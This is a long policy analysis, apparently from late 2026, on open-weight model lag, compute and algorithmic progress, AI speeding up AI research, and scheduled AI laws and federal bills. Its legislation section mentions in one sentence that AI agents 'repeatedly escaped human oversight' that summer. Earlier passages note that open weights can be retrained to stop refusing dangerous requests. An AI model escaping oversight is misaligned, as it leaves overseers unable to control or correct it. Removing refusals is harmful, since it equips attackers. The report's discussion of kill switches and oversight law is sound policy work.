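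Publishing a model's weights makes its abilities permanently available, but its behavior can still change. Anyone with suitable hardware can train it further to add skills or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The original developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it.

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models, whose weights developers keep private. According to Epoch AI, they trailed by an average of four months in general capability in the first five months of 2026, a gap it compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap was slightly wider than in October 2025. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put it at about three months. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI found in October that open-weight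 models were six to seven months behind.

Benchmarks can make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for well-known tests. But people also use these models for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models successful.

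Open-weight models trail the best closed models by four months, so most of what the closed models could do in early August 2026 is now permanently public. If the gaps stay the same, an open-weight model about as capable as Argon will appear around February 2027, and one with similar cybersecurity skills in April or May. Google gave its cybersecurity partners Argon 13 days before everyone else, but on this schedule defenders will have about half a year before attackers can run a similar model without Google's safeguards.

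The lag is not settled. Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers could stop publishing their best models, or closed developers could make theirs harder to copy. MiniMax used more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude to train its own models, according to an Anthropic disclosure that Denain and Wu cite. Better protection against such copying could widen the gap, but it would not affect models people have already downloaded.

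By 2031, today's open-weight models will be far behind the best ones, which will make them less useful to a company competing for customers. The gap will matter less to a criminal who only needs a model to write convincing fraud messages or find flaws in old software that nobody has updated. A 2026 model that is good enough for these tasks will still be good enough in 2031, and will probably be much cheaper to run.

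## Does committed computing power determine what AI will be able to do?

Companies have committed to far more computing power than they have today, so further progress in AI is very likely. Predicting from these commitments how capable AI will be in 2031 is much harder, because better methods have contributed about as much to past progress as hardware has, and AI models now seem to be helping researchers find such methods faster.

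### The inputs to progress

A developer can use its computing power to train new models, to run experiments that compare possible methods, or for inference, which serves customers and also runs the AI agents that write code for the developer's own researchers. The physical build-out limits developers' total computing power, but each developer decides how to divide its share and can change that division quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

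Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, so a method that halves what a model needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of this gain that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for the whole training process, with several near 3-fold. Over five years, a 3-fold annual gain would make each chip 243 times as effective, and a 10-fold gain would make it 100,000 times as effective. These results differ by a factor of about 400, while the hardware ceiling for 2031 is 13 times the floor.

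Developers also need data, which the build-out does not supply. They buy some of it from companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI, but there are hardly any public estimates of what they spend. A data shortage may matter less than it seems, because many improvements to algorithms also get more out of the same data.

### A model that ties capability to hardware

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how much a hardware slowdown would delay AI progress if algorithmic progress also depends on hardware. It measures AI progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

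They assume that the time horizon depends on training computing *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*, that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that each improvement affects how hard the next one is to find. If *E* is the computing used for experiments, *A* improves at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where β and λ are positive constants. In the long run, *A* then grows λ/β times as fast as *E* in percentage terms.

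If developers also keep splitting their research computing between training and experiments in the same way, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research computing.

The historical data fit this fairly well. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's research computing grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. They took the company's spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into calculations using rough assumptions about chips and prices.

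Models of different sizes within an open-weight family, such as Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5, use the same algorithms, so comparing them helps separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms. Across these two families, ten times as much computing power for training lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models.

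Their forecasting formula is:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past computing growth) × future computing growth

The formula is easiest to use if growth is counted in doublings. A time horizon that doubles every seven months doubles 1.71 times a year, and the fraction in brackets is about 1. Suppose computing power then grows only 1.7-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips would grow in 2031 even at the ceiling. That is 0.77 doublings a year, so the time horizon would double every 16 months. Going from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take one working month, or about 170 hours, requires 4.4 doublings, which would take about two and a half years at the old pace and almost six at the new pace.

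Whitfill and colleagues' own forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its computing costs through 2030. Under that projection, computing power grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

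Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening in the largest models is real, the delays also grow, and AI becomes able to do one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

### Do better algorithms depend on computing power?

The forecast assumes that committed computing power determines what AI will be able to do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this. Earlier research had estimated that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it needed to perform equally well. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of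 ten.

Most of the reconstructed gains came from replacing an older kind of recurrent network with transformers and from balancing model size and training data better. Both changes help large models more than small ones. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. By extrapolation, the two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gains at 2023 scale, measured in logarithms.

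If they are right, some of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of new ideas actually comes from a few old ones that help more on larger computers, and that progress would fade as hardware growth slowed. But their test models had at most 30 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way. Their experiments also show only that developers need computing power to benefit from good ideas, and finding those ideas might take much less.

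*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure whether more research labor can make up for a shortage of computing power. It used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but its two versions of the calculation gave conflicting answers. A 2026 METR research note by two economists who also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* states that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

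Computing power for experiments probably limits progress, because developers would otherwise have little reason to spend so much on it. But the data since 2024 suggest that capability need not stay proportional to hardware.

### Time horizons have grown faster than the model assumed

The time horizon doubled about every 210 days before 2024, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth in a year. METR measured a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but an 80% time horizon of only 70 minutes.

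Computing power did not speed up nearly as much. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase in the time horizon is about 2.1 times as much growth as a threefold increase in capacity. Better chips narrow that gap but do not close it. In the data Whitfill and colleagues used, by contrast, the time horizon and computing power grew at nearly the same rate.

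A new training method is the most likely reason AI capabilities began improving faster. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress sped up on three of four measures of capability after developers introduced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may have been slower elsewhere.

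The time horizon is also becoming less useful as a measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough.

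### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on computing power used for training, staffing, AI use and the performance of released and unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

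METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
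|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training computing does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

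According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Seeing that evidence might not settle the matter, since METR notes that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

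Anthropic's public statements have also been less informative than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

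The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models show a similar speed-up only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same kind of training on a large scale a year after OpenAI. If AI agents had caused a second speed-up on top of the first, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

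This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025. But METR has seen evidence about 2026 that nostalgebraist has not, so most plausibly a new training method started the acceleration and AI assistance now accounts for a growing part of it. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should speed up further in 2027 as the models improve, whereas the effect of a one-time change in training should level off.

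### Why faster research makes hardware a worse guide

If AI helps researchers find better algorithms, those algorithms produce better AI, which helps with the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows by 1%
- how much AI capability improves when algorithms become 1% more efficient
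- how much research effort effectively grows when capability improves by 1%

If the product is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more people or chips. If it is less than 1, the loop adds to progress but cannot sustain acceleration by itself.

They estimate from past data that the first number is about 1 and the second is about 6.5, on a scale where 1% of capability is 0.01 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The product exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived, which gives a product of about 0.6. They also think the figure has been rising.

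Even when the product is below 1, small changes in the loop have large effects. In the model, the long-run growth that a given increase in hardware and staff can support is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − product). If the 9% rose to 13%, the product would rise to about 0.85, and the same increase would eventually support almost three times as much growth. Nobody can yet measure the productivity effect accurately enough to rule out such a change, so even a perfect forecast of the number of chips would leave capability very uncertain.

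The loop could also weaken. AI may speed up only some parts of the work, and the rest could hold up progress. The room for improvement may shrink too, since software that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double its efficiency. AI could also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, because a computer can quickly check whether a training program runs faster but not whether a business plan is good.

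### Forecasts from fast to slow

The most prominent forecast of fast AI progress comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Such a system would be good enough that a leading company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

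METR's assessment influenced this forecast more than any other evidence. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Simple extrapolations of research skill, productivity and automation now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

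This relies heavily on one uncertain number. Starting from METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, and again attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, would give an effect of only about 1.3. The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. But the group has checked its earlier predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this to about 75%.

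OpenAI's own target is only slightly later. It aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 date is a goal rather than a forecast, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in its researchers' code and experiments.

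In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) expects much slower progress because AI does worse on real research than on benchmarks. Extrapolating from benchmark scores suggests that the best models in September 2026 could do 27-hour tasks with 80% success. Data from inside OpenAI and Google point to tasks of only about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. At OpenAI, this task length also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

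OpenAI's results look better with a lower bar for success. Its agents complete 46% of tasks that take a researcher two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers may also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, and Anthropic's agents may be better. Still, these objections probably explain only part of the gap, which is more than 100-fold.

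| Forecast or goal | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI preferred to the best human researchers | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025, if past trends continue | One-month software tasks, 50% success | 2029 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025, with slower hardware growth | One-month software tasks, 50% success | 2033 |

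Different expectations about hardware explain little of the disagreement over the next year or two. Companies have already settled most of the computing power for 2027, and the slowdown in OpenAI's projection starts only around 2028. The fast forecasters expect AI researchers to make so much progress with the existing chips that a later slowdown hardly matters. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out in their model by assuming that only computing power for experiments produces better algorithms. Naam doubts that benchmark scores show how well AI can do research.

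A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is possible, but the published evidence does not justify calling it likely. The best argument for it depends on data that Anthropic has redacted, and in the data OpenAI has released, agents fail about half of the tasks that would take a person a few hours. But the 2033 date for month-long tasks already looks too late. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Even if the time horizon had doubled only every 16 months from then on, it would reach a working month in early 2031.

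### Which gains are close to certain

More hardware would achieve little without better algorithms. If algorithms stopped improving today, time horizons at the end of 2031 would be about 1.5 times as long as they are now if hardware stayed at the floor, and five times as long if it reached the ceiling. These estimates are based on the Llama and Qwen results and assume that developers' training runs grow in line with the world's stock of AI chips. At the pace of early 2026, a fivefold increase would take about eight months.

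Today's abilities will almost certainly become cheaper and more widely available. The chips to run today's models already exist, people have downloaded capable open-weight models, and even much slower algorithmic progress would keep reducing the computing power each task needs. Further gains in programming and mathematics are almost as certain, because developers can use additional chips to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. By the end of 2031, AI will very likely complete at least half of well-specified programming tasks that take a person a month.

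Reliability is much less certain, since a model that completes long tasks half the time may complete only short ones 80% of the time. Performance is also much less certain on work that is hard to check, such as choosing a promising research question or managing a project with vague goals. More computing power will probably help with both, but nobody has a tested formula for how much. Most of the hardware in 2028 will come from factories and contracts that already exist, but AI could by then be doing most of the research at leading developers or still failing at much of what a researcher does in an afternoon.

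## Which AI laws are already scheduled, and how firm are they?

A law with a start date is also a commitment, but lawmakers usually face much smaller consequences for breaking it than a company does for breaking a chip contract. The European Union, California, New York and China already have binding rules for frontier developers, and the last new duty aimed at them starts in August 2027. Most of these rules require developers to test their models, publish documents and report incidents, but few let a government stop a model. The United States has no federal law that requires a risk evaluation before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on December 4, 2026. Most of the strongest federal proposal is very unlikely to take effect before the end of 2028.

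### The calendar to 2031

The EU dates below come from a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, and from the legal text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Start date | Duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| August 15, 2023 | China: security assessment and registration before a public launch | Cyberspace Administration of China |
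| August 2, 2025 | EU: duties on general-purpose models | European Commission's AI Office, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| September 1, 2025 | China: labels on AI-generated content | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| January 1, 2026 | California: safety frameworks and incident reports | State attorney general |
| December 2, 2026 | EU: ban on "nudification" tools | Mainly national authorities |
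| January 1, 2027 | New York: safety frameworks and faster incident reports | State attorney general |
| August 2, 2027 | EU: general-purpose models released before August 2025 have to comply | AI Office |
| December 2, 2027 | EU: high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Mainly national authorities |
| August 2, 2028 | EU: high-risk AI inside regulated products | Mainly national authorities |
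| August 2, 2030 | EU: older high-risk systems used by public authorities | Mainly national authorities |
| August 2, 2031 | EU: Commission reports on how enforcement has worked | None |

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rules for frontier developers outside China. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer also has to test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, which would be almost $2 billion for a company with revenue of $65 billion. The Commission can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, but the developer could still use it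 elsewhere.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act puts most of its duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which most AI rules don't cover. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earns every eight minutes at its August 2026 revenue rate.

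New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier AI bill in the spring of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California and New York can punish a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but neither state's law lets officials block a release.

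China's government can block the launch of some generative AI services. Its 2023 rules require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which in practice means getting approval before launch. The rules mainly concern the output that users see. They don't cover models that a company uses only for research or offers only abroad.

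No new rules for frontier developers are scheduled to take effect from 2029 to 2031. If lawmakers pass no more laws and repeal none, developers in 2031 will face the same rules that apply at the end of 2027.

### How the EU moved its own deadline

The EU's AI Act took more than three years to become law, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force on August 1, 2024. Most duties for high-risk systems, which include managing risks, keeping records and letting people oversee the system, were due to start on August 2, 2026. These duties mainly concern particular uses of AI and depend on technical standards that turn the Act's general wording into tests a company can pass.

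The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties, citing delays in writing the standards and in setting up national authorities. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, so without standards companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

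The European Commission proposed the delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on November 19, 2025. Under that proposal, the duties would have started once standards were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, made the dates fixed. They approved the final text in June, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the old deadline, by which time some companies had already spent money to comply and others had held off, betting on a delay.

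The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that delaying them doesn't fix this. People who support the requirements object that job applicants rejected by faulty software will have to wait another 16 months for protection. Both sides can reasonably worry about another delay, because most of the standards were still unfinished 14 months before the new deadline. If another delay took eight months to pass, the Commission would have to propose it by early April 2027, so its plans should be clear by the spring.

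The rules for general-purpose models kept to their schedule. The duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to impose fines a year later. These rules were easier to start because a single office enforces them against a small number of companies. They also didn't have to wait for official standards, which the Commission has not requested yet. A code of practice, published about two months late, serves as a substitute. Meta refused to sign it, but the legal duties still apply to Meta.

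According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment left those duties in place and gave the AI Office more enforcement powers. But it weakened one rule that already applied. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they only have to support staff in learning about it. So a duty that has already started is safer than one that has not, though legislators can still change it.

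### Legislative lead times

Lawmaking has a lead time too. The table measures it from the first official proposal to the day the rule applies.

| Rule | Proposed | Applies | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties, products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| EU high-risk duties, other uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| New York's frontier law | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
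| California's frontier law | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| China's generative AI rules | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |

The EU's high-risk duties will have taken longer to come into effect than a new cutting-edge chip factory takes to build. But a state can pass a frontier AI law in about the time it takes to build a data center, and China's regulator has acted in less time than buyers of AI chips usually wait for delivery.

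A fast lawmaking process makes rules easier to introduce and undo. China's regulator can rewrite its own measures, while the EU needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council to change its law. California's legislature can change its law in a single session.

### What the federal proposals would let the government stop

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that were open in Washington in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

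| Proposal | Status | What the government could stop | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft, two Democrats and one Republican | Dangerous releases, and capability growth beyond set limits | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, Adam Schiff | Any advanced model that lacks approval | Independent organizations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill, Lori Trahan | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |

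The SAFE AI Act would go furthest because it also covers what happens inside a company before release. It would let CAISI, a federal testing center, make developers accept limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs they use to develop them. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Since computing power is one of those inputs, CAISI could also limit how much of the hardware already on order a developer uses for training, which none of the laws in the calendar allows.

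None of these proposals can become law quickly. Targeted News Service dates the SAFE AI Act's draft text to December 2, and its notice of Schiff's bill is from December 3. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but must start the process over. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

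Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress had passed it on the day the draft came out, the measures would not have started until June 2028. If the president signed it at the end of June 2027, which would be very fast for a bill this ambitious, they would start at the end of December 2028. At its recent pace, Google would release two more generations of its main model before then. If the president signed it after July 20, 2027, the main duties would begin under the next president.

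The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders is the exception. It would apply almost immediately, so on the same schedule it could exist by mid-2027.

How soon the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts could work depends on how long the Commerce Department would need to build a regulator and recruit people who can judge frontier models. If that took one year, the main parts of either law could be working by mid-2028. If it took two years, as long as the gap between the AI Act's entry into force and the AI Office's first power to fine, they would be working by mid-2029. Independent testers might shorten the wait, because the government would not have to hire all the experts itself.

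### The dispute over state laws

For more than a year, the main obstacle to a federal AI law has been disagreement over whether it should override state laws (preemption). Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. Democratic congressman Scott Peters backed an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

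Opponents fear that Congress will replace working state laws with something weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organizations made this argument in a September letter to Senate leaders, asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered a June House draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

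The opponents have been gaining ground, though not steadily:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI rules.
- The June 2026 House draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- The first FRONTIER Act, in July, limited this to three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.
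- A Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- None of the three proposals open in December would override stronger state laws.

A federal override of state AI laws could do the most harm in its first years. Congress could cancel state duties on the day the law is signed, 18 months before the federal duties that replace them take effect. Developers would then face fewer rules than they do now, just as AI might be taking over much of its own development. The SAFE AI Act avoids this gap by letting states keep their laws.

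California could tighten its rules without waiting for Congress. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations for state-set safety standards, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. A bill passed in the 2027 session would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, months before most provisions of any new federal law would. Governor Gavin Newsom, who published the recommendations, leaves office in January 2027, so the decision will fall to his successor.

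### The White House and the next elections

The White House has moved toward oversight but has not backed a binding law like these. In June it was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), although President Trump had signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity days earlier. Bullock traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking skills. Before that, the administration had mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

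A policy that isn't written into law is easy to reverse. President Biden's order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The next president could drop the audits just as easily.

| Date | Event | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 | New Congress | Sponsors have to reintroduce their bills, and Democrats take control |
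| January 2027 | New governor of California | State-set safety standards |
| November 7, 2028 | US presidential election | Who enforces any federal law |
| January 20, 2029 | New president | Audits and testing that rest on executive policy |
| Mid-2029 | European Parliament election | Further changes to the AI Act |

Democratic control of Congress makes hearings and votes on AI more likely, but any federal AI law before January 2029 will almost certainly need Trump's agreement, because he can veto bills and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The 2028 campaign may push both parties toward stricter rules. A poll for the newsletter Transformer, which Hashim and colleagues cite, found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

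### Does law slip more than hardware?

Legal deadlines seem to slip more than those for large hardware projects. The AI Act originally gave companies 24 months to prepare for most high-risk duties and now gives them 40. Three of the four large data centers whose progress can be checked in Epoch AI's data reached their expected size by November 2026, and TSMC's second Arizona fab is ahead of schedule. Hardware can also slip badly, as the gas pipeline for Oracle's New Mexico campus did, but that delay affected only one site. The vote in Brussels to postpone the AI Act's duties applied to companies across the EU.

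AI laws are easier to postpone than chip fabs, in large part because delay does less harm to the people who decide on it. A company that leaves a fab half-finished loses money every month and still owes its customers chips. Legislators who postpone a legal duty face no comparable loss, and the companies they regulate often welcome the delay.

### How fast can lawmakers react to a shock?

The EU's ban on nudification tools, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, is a recent example of emergency lawmaking. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the AI Act did not include the ban. Around New Year 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images, some of children. Parliament added a ban to its version of the proposal in March, and the final regulation, signed on July 8, cites an "urgent need" for it. The ban has applied since December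 2.

Lawmakers took about six months to pass the ban and 11 to put it into effect. They moved quickly partly because they could add it to a bill that was already in progress and had to pass before August. The harm was also easy to understand, and few companies wanted to defend the product. A ban on a dangerous ability of a leading model would face much more resistance.

The US Congress has written AI bills quickly but has not passed them. On July 23, 2026, a Democratic and a Republican congressman introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026)). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’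 under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill was still only a proposal by late November, even though AI agents had repeatedly escaped human oversight that summer. Congress can move much faster after a large enough shock. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

A legislature could ban a use of AI within weeks, while a memory maker that learned of a shortage tomorrow would need more than three years to produce chips in a new fab. Law is therefore a faster way to respond to a crisis than building hardware, but scheduled laws are also less reliable commitments than hardware projects in quiet times.

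But 45 days is a long time if a dangerous model is already spreading, and laws written in a hurry can be bad. An emergency power that already exists could work within hours, which is the best argument for passing that part of the SAFE AI Act early, even if the rest takes years. To use it, officials would have to know what evidence justifies an order and who may give it. The Bureau of AI warns that developers also need to test the shutdown beforehand.

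## Which safety measures must be decided before the hardware is built?

A safety measure that needs new hardware can affect only hardware made after the measure has been chosen and designed. Even if lawmakers act within weeks of a crisis, they can't add a circuit to a chip already in a data center. For chips in use in 2031, most of the useful time to decide runs out by early 2028. Measures that need only new software can be decided later.

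### A chip feature mandated in mid-2027

Suppose Congress passed a law in mid-2027 that required a new safety feature in every AI chip. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If this change took two and a half years, the first chips with the feature would go on sale at the start of 2030. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a wider estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough chips have the feature.

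The table shows what share of the world's AI computing power would have the feature at the end of 2031. It uses the floor and ceiling for chip sales estimated earlier, and a middle case in which sales stay at 30 million H100-equivalents a year.

| Design time | First chips on sale | Floor | Flat sales | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Start of 2029 | 19% | 45% | 84% |
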